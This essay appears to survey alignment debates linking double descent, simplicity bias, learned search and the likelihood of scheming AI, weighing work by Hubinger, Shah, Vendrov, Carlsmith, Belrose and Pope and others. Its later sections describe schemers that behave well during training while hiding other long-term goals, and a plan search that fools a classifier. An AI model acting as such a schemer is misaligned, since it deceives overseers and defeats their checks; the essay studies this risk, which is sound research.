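A program that solves mazes by search can be much shorter than a table of the best moves. There are 100,352 loop-free mazes on a 4 × 4 grid. With 16 starting cells and 15 possible goals for each, a table of the best next move has about 24 million entries and takes about 48 million bits, at two bits per move. On a 5 × 5 grid, the table takes about 670 billion bits. A program that explores outward from the start until it reaches the goal might take a few thousand bits, and the same program works on both grids.

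### From generalizing to simple

Evan Hubinger added a claim about scale in two blog posts of December 2019, *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"* and *Inductive biases stick around*. The argument has five steps:

1. Past the interpolation threshold, every model fits its training data perfectly, so when a larger model does better on new data, the improvement must come from inductive bias.
2. The inductive bias of stochastic gradient descent is roughly a preference for simplicity.
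3. So among models with zero training error, larger ones are simpler.
4. Learned search is a simple, compressed policy.
5. So growing scale is no reason to expect less of it, and may favor it.

Hubinger wanted to refute the idea that inductive bias will stop mattering as machine learning scales up. In Bayesian statistics, a prior (what one believed before seeing the data) matters less as data accumulate, and some people expected the same of inductive bias. A commenter on the second post pointed out that the bias matters less when a fixed model gets more data, but more when a larger model is trained on the same data.

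The argument depends most on step 2. Hubinger supports it in a footnote, arguing that if two hypotheses fit equally well and one generalizes better, then by Occam's razor that one must be simpler. He infers simplicity from generalization instead of measuring it, and in some of the cases where researchers did measure it, greater simplicity did not come with better generalization. In the isotropic regression example, the norm of the weights kept falling while the error rose. In diffusion models, the preference for well-behaved fits led to a function that memorized the training faces.

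Mingard and colleagues provide better support for step 2. They studied networks with random weights and measured complexity separately from test error. Simple functions were far more common than complex ones, and networks with a weaker bias toward simplicity did worse on simple targets. This evidence covers small networks with 128 possible inputs and image experiments that measured jaggedness.

It is also unclear which kind of simplicity step 3 refers to. Hubinger does not think larger networks have lower Kolmogorov complexity as they stand, because their weights contain a lot of noise. The claim is about an "essential complexity" that excludes the noise, but the post gives no way to measure it. The closest thing to a test is Wilson's observation that larger networks past the peak can also be more compressible.

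Rohin Shah, who wrote about both posts in the Alignment Newsletter, asked why there should be a peak at all. He argued that whatever makes training choose good models acts throughout training and at every model size, so it should also help a model at the threshold. Hubinger replied that training mostly fits the data, with inductive bias choosing among models that fit equally well, and that at the threshold there are hardly any such models to choose from. Nakkiran and colleagues offer much the same intuition. Shah was not satisfied, because training often includes a penalty on large weights, which acts all the time, not only when models fit equally well.

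An example from Shah shows that the tiebreaker account works, at least in linear regression. The true weights are (1, 1), and noise has shifted the labels of two training points. The input (−1, 3) is labeled 3 instead of 2, and the input (0, 1) is labeled 0 instead of 1. Only the weights (−3, 0) fit both points, and their squared distance from the true weights is 17. Without the second point, infinitely many pairs of weights fit, and the minimum-norm solution is (−0.3, 0.9), with a squared distance of only 1.7. The preference for small weights is the same in both cases, but it has no effect with two points because only one pair of weights fits. Shah is right, though, that a well-tuned explicit penalty removes the peak, as Hastie and colleagues showed.

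The peak over training time is harder to explain this way, because a single network would have to memorize the noise in one way and then switch to a less harmful way. Shah found this rather implausible, but something like it does seem to happen. In large convolutional networks trained on noisy labels, the output became less sensitive to small changes in the input late in training, while the networks still fit the noise.

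Shah also noticed that part of the peak in Belkin and colleagues' two-layer networks came from the training procedure. Below the threshold, each network started from the weights of the previous, smaller one, while above it each network started afresh. Without this reuse of weights, accuracy at the threshold was about 85 percent instead of 80, and the peak was so small that Shah thought it could be noise. Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments later convinced Shah that double descent is real, but not that it is common in practice.

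Early stopping makes the argument harder to apply. As another commenter on the second post objected, the peak appears when networks train for far longer than necessary, and with early stopping performance usually improves smoothly with size. A larger model may then do better partly because it can fit more and partly because its inductive bias is better, so step 1 no longer separates the two effects, though inductive bias still matters.

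Large language models mostly fall outside step 1, because they train on far more text than they could store. Hubinger holds that inductive bias matters everywhere except right at the threshold, since a model that has trained for only a few steps has not learned enough from the data to override it. Double descent is not evidence for this view, though it may be right. Shah, who expected powerful systems to have far too few parameters to fit their data, thought the case for learned search should not depend on double descent. Human brains also have far too few parameters to fit their data, and Shah counts humans as an example of learned search.

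### From simple to short

John Maxwell, in a comment on *Inductive biases stick around*, suggested that people stop using the word "simple", because in machine learning it usually means either smooth or short to describe. A tall square wave has a very short description but is not smooth, because it jumps up and down. The path of a random walk is smoother but takes much longer to describe. Penalizing large weights makes a network smoother without shortening its description, while rounding the weights shortens the description without making the network smoother. The argument for learned search assumes that gradient descent favors functions with short descriptions, so it fails if gradient descent favors smooth functions instead.

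A bias toward smooth functions might even make learned search less likely. In a maze, closing one corridor can reverse the best first move, so a small change in the input can abruptly change a good planner's output.

Most of the evidence from images concerns smoothness or weight norm. The best evidence for a bias toward short descriptions comes from networks with random weights on tiny binary tasks. The evidence from modular addition is mixed. In grokking, networks replace a stored table with a much shorter rule. But when Varma and colleagues further trained networks that had already learned the rule, using only a small part of the data, the networks went back to a table. Maxwell expects description length to matter eventually, because an advanced AI would benefit from removing redundancy in its own thinking, but doubts that gradient descent favors short descriptions now.

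Furman (2026), in *Deep learning as program synthesis*, argues the opposite and hypothesizes that deep learning succeeds because it is a tractable search for simple programs that explain the data. The ideal version of this search is Solomonoff induction, which considers every possible program and gives more weight to shorter ones, but no computer can carry it out. On this hypothesis, if the labels are real, a short program explains them, so training finds it and the network generalizes. If the labels are random, no short program explains them, so training must overcome its bias toward short programs and find a long one, effectively a lookup table.

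This fits the random-label results, but they would be the same without any such bias. Furman therefore relies more on cases in which researchers have worked out a network's algorithm from its weights. One is modular addition. Another is InceptionV1, an image classifier in which a unit that responds to dog heads takes its input from units for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. The same edge-detecting units help find wheels, faces, buildings and other things.

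Furman defines a program as a solution made of simple pieces, each of which takes only a few inputs. If a piece could take all the inputs, it could be a lookup table for the whole task. But the definition does not require the program to be short. Each piece of Chatterjee's layered lookup tables also takes only a few inputs, and the layered tables can memorize random data.

The essay acknowledges several gaps in its argument. The known cases prove that networks can learn algorithms built from parts, but not that they always do, or that training has a consistent bias toward simplicity. It is also unclear what it means for a network to contain a particular program. Programs are discrete but weights are continuous, so as the weights move from one network to another that works differently, there is no obvious point where the first program ends and the second begins. Finally, it is unclear how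 gradient descent, which uses only the local slope of the loss, could carry out a search that is far too slow to do directly.

In the comments, Furman gives an example of short programs that training cannot find. A pseudorandom function uses a secret key to turn inputs into outputs that look random to anyone without the key. Suppose such a function, with a 128-bit key, assigned a label to every CIFAR-10 image. The function and its key might take a few thousand bits to write down, compared with 166,000 for a table of the labels. But if gradient descent could find the function and key in a reasonable time, it could also break the encryption that depends on such functions. So a network would have to memorize these labels as it memorizes random ones, even though a short program produced them.

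Less exotic rules can be nearly as hard to learn. A commenter on the essay gives the example of checking whether an odd number of *k* particular digits, out of *n* binary digits, are 1. The rule is short, but learning it takes close to *n*^*k* steps, which is 100 million for *k* = 4 and *n* = 100. The commenter also recalls an experiment that combined *k* easy image problems in the same way. Networks stopped learning at about *k* = 4, but could reach about *k* = 20 if they also received the answer to each easy problem. Power and colleagues' networks likewise failed to learn a cubic formula barely longer than addition.

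Gradient descent therefore seems to favor programs that it can build through small changes that each lower the loss. Many of these programs are also short, which would explain why gradient descent often looks as if it favors them because they are short.

### From short to search

Even a strong preference for short descriptions would not single out search. In a loop-free maze, the rule "follow one wall" is at least as short as a search program and works on every grid, but it involves no planning or comparison of options. Wall-following takes longer routes, so the reward for speed, rather than the preference for short descriptions, would favor search here. Maxwell makes the general point that two kinds of policy can both be compressible and have nothing else in common.

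Search also gets much of its brevity from loops, which ordinary networks cannot use freely. As a commenter on Hubinger's second post explains, a perceptron uses each weight once per input, so it needs separate weights for every round of a loop. If one round takes 1,000 bits to describe, 50 rounds still take about 1,000 bits in a program but 50,000 in such a network. Gradient descent would also have to learn each round separately. A transformer applies the same weights to every token, but in parallel, so one application cannot use the result of another within the same layer. Recurrent networks, which feed their output back in, are the main exception. Musat's theorem, which ties small weights to short programs, covers networks that apply the same layers repeatedly.

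The objection is weaker for a language model that writes out its reasoning. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the network runs in a loop. But a search that uses this loop is different from one hidden within a single pass through the network, which is what people worried about learned search usually have in mind.

Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, objects that search takes too much computation. The shortest program for a task is often a search because description length ignores how long a program takes to run. An extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list until it is in order. It is probably the shortest sorting program, but it needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten items. A network can do only a fixed amount of computation, for example 50 sequential steps with 100 million multiplications each, and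 training looks for the weights that perform best within that limit. Computation used to compare options is not available for a better direct policy. Vendrov doubts that gradient descent favors short descriptions strongly enough to outweigh this disadvantage.

When a commenter argued that simple behaviors fill more of parameter space, Vendrov replied with an example about matrices. A matrix that collapses some directions to zero computes a simpler function, and each such function may take up more of parameter space than any one function that keeps all directions. But almost every random matrix keeps all directions, because there are many more functions of that kind. Mingard and colleagues found the same pattern in networks with large random weights.

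Vendrov allows for exceptions. Training may favor search where there are few regularities to exploit, as for agents in random mazes. Evolution did favor short descriptions because it had to fit its instructions into a genome, and future training methods might have a similar bottleneck. The argument also doesn't rule out other worrying kinds of policy. A thermostat keeps a room near a target temperature without searching, and a network could pursue a target without search in a much more sophisticated way.

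Part of the disagreement is about what "search" means. Vendrov uses it to mean evaluating a number of candidates and returning the best. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, uses it for any general method that takes in a problem and returns a plan that solves it. People rarely list many options, but they break large problems into smaller ones and apply the same methods to each. Wentworth expects training to favor this approach because it works on so many problems. But Wentworth also doubts, with low confidence, that general-purpose search reduces description length at all in current architectures.

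Under a very loose definition of search, every classifier would count as searching, because it scores every possible answer and picks the highest. The network that adds modulo 113 does this with its 113 possible answers. The memorization experiments show networks replacing a lookup table with a rule, but none shows a network replacing a rule with search.

### From search to scheming

One argument for expecting scheming skips most of this chain and counts possible models instead. Joe Carlsmith discusses it in his report *Scheming AIs*. A model that gets a high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training helps it reach that goal later. So, on this argument, more of the possible models that do well in training are schemers than non-schemers, and one should expect training to produce a schemer.

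Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody of the counting argument. In the parody, a network that generalizes must compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs. More functions therefore overfit than generalize, so training should produce networks that overfit.

Belrose and Pope's example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, which gives 19,999^100,000,000 possible functions. About 10^430,096,561 of these get every training problem right. The share of those with more than 50 percent test accuracy was too small for Belrose and Pope's software to compute, but a standard approximation puts it at about one in 10^185,000,000. If counting functions were a good guide, the network would fail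 on new sums, but real networks learn to generalize. Training can also reach the bad functions, since the experiments with poisoned losses produced networks that fit the training set and failed on everything else.

They blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should treat all possibilities as equally likely unless we have a reason not to. The probabilities it gives depend on how we divide up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle.

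- If both endpoints are random, the second must fall on the third of the circle opposite the first, so the answer is 1/3.
- If the chord crosses a random point on a radius at right angles, the point must lie in the inner half of the radius, so the answer is 1/2.
- If the chord's midpoint is a random point in the circle, it must lie within a smaller circle of half the radius, so the answer is 1/4.

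The question has no answer until someone specifies how the chord is drawn, and the same applies to the goals of an AI. The post still treats counting arguments as some evidence, but weaker evidence the further they are from how training works. It also gives an example from biology. Among all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a tiny fraction would give it legs, but evolution produces legs readily.

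Hubinger objects that Belrose and Pope count functions when they should count algorithms, and that counting algorithms predicts that networks generalize. In the evenness example from the first section, once 100 of the 256 answers are known, the rule is only one of 2^156 functions that fit. Now suppose that a learner runs random strings of bits as programs, that the rule takes 10 bits, and that a table listing all 256 answers takes 256 bits. One string in 2^10 begins with the rule, and only one in 2^100 begins with a table that fits, so the rule is 2^90 times as common as all those tables combined. This is because a short program leaves the rest of the string free, and every way of filling it gives another copy of the same algorithm.

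This answers the parody of the counting argument, but it turns the counting argument into an argument about simplicity. Belrose replied that weighting programs by length builds in a substantive assumption, and that nothing guarantees that random programs resemble neural networks. The experiments with random weights do show some resemblance, because simple functions take up much more of the parameter space than complex ones. However, they provide no evidence about how much of that space scheming would take up.

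Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, agrees that counting functions is a mistake and argues that the relevant quantity is the volume of parameter space that leads to scheming. The experiments support this measure, since a function's share of parameter space was a good predictor of how often gradient descent found it. Hubinger also accepts counting parameter settings, but says nobody understands parameter space well enough to do it. Turner thinks this makes the counting argument nearly worthless as evidence. His conclusion applies to models that learn to predict text and then get light training on human feedback, not to systems that developers deliberately train to pursue goals.

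Carlsmith prefers a looser version of the argument, which he accepts is not rigorous, but he thinks that we should still give scheming substantial weight given our ignorance. Suppose Bob went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we don't know what he likes, it seems reasonable to think that he probably ate Chinese food. Now suppose we learn that he went golfing last week, when he could have chosen from a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses. Counting the options would have led us to guess wrong about his leisure, but that is little evidence about what he ate. Similarly, learning that networks don't overfit should lower the probability of scheming only if whatever prevents overfitting also prevents scheming.

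This is a fair reply to the claim that the parody rules out scheming. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less, and refuting an argument for scheming is not enough to justify a number that low. But unlike the restaurants in Carlsmith's example, goals have no agreed way of being counted, so how much weight "substantial" stands for depends on the list of goals one starts with.

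A preference for simplicity is the obvious candidate for what prevents overfitting, and some people think this preference favors schemers, because a schemer can have a very simple goal, while a well-behaved model needs the more complicated goal that its developers intended. In a comment on the essay, Steven Byrnes treats this and the counting argument as two versions of the same argument. On his account, a description that leaves the goal blank is shorter than one that specifies it, and whatever happens to fill the blank becomes the goal.

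On the other hand, a schemer needs extra machinery to work out when to behave and what to hide. Suppose that its goal saves *k* bits of description and the machinery costs *m* bits. If training favored short descriptions exactly as random programs do, the odds of a schemer would be

2^(*k* − *m*) to 1.

With *k* = 100 and *m* = 90, a schemer is about a thousand times as likely as a well-behaved model. With *m* = 110, it is about a thousandth as likely. Nobody has measured either number. Carlsmith thinks the extra reasoning a schemer must do matters more than its simpler goal, and so considers the simplicity argument weak. Byrnes adds that keeping track of both the truth and a cover story takes extra computation, which counts against scheming if training favors fast programs.

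Belrose and Pope think that the known biases of networks are evidence against scheming. Networks favor functions that change little when their input changes a little, but a schemer must change its behavior completely when some subtle cue suggests that it is no longer in training. This evidence is relevant but weak. The experiments measured small changes to pixels, and a cue that is subtle to a person may be large in a network's internal features. Networks also learn abrupt exceptions when the training data contain them, as the memorized sums in Du and colleagues' addition network show, although the data would contain no examples of a betrayal that was never triggered in training.

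They also question whether an internal search would make a system pursue its objective in dangerous ways. A hospital planner might use a language model to propose *N* plans for an operation and a classifier to estimate the chance that each will lead to a malpractice suit, then pick the plan with the lowest estimate. With a very large *N*, it might choose a plan that fools the classifier, such as having staff clean the room forever and never operate. It would be unlikely to choose a plan to blackmail the hospital, because nothing in the classifier's training would give such a plan an extreme score. Search can therefore be harmful without involving scheming. But the search in this example only picks from a list of plans for an operation, while Carlsmith is concerned with models that reason about long-term goals as people do.

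In the clearest experiment on goals raised in discussion of the essay, Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on CoinRun levels in which the coin was always at the far right. The agent learned to go right rather than to get the coin. When the coin was moved in only a couple of percent of the training levels, the agent learned to get it. Simple counting gives the wrong prediction here, as it does for addition, because countless strange policies would also have fit the altered levels.

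Byrnes replies that this agent was far too limited to scheme. Changing the levels worked because going right and getting the coin now required different actions, which earned different rewards. A capable schemer that understood its training would collect the coin whatever its goal was, so it would earn the same reward as an agent whose goal was the coin.
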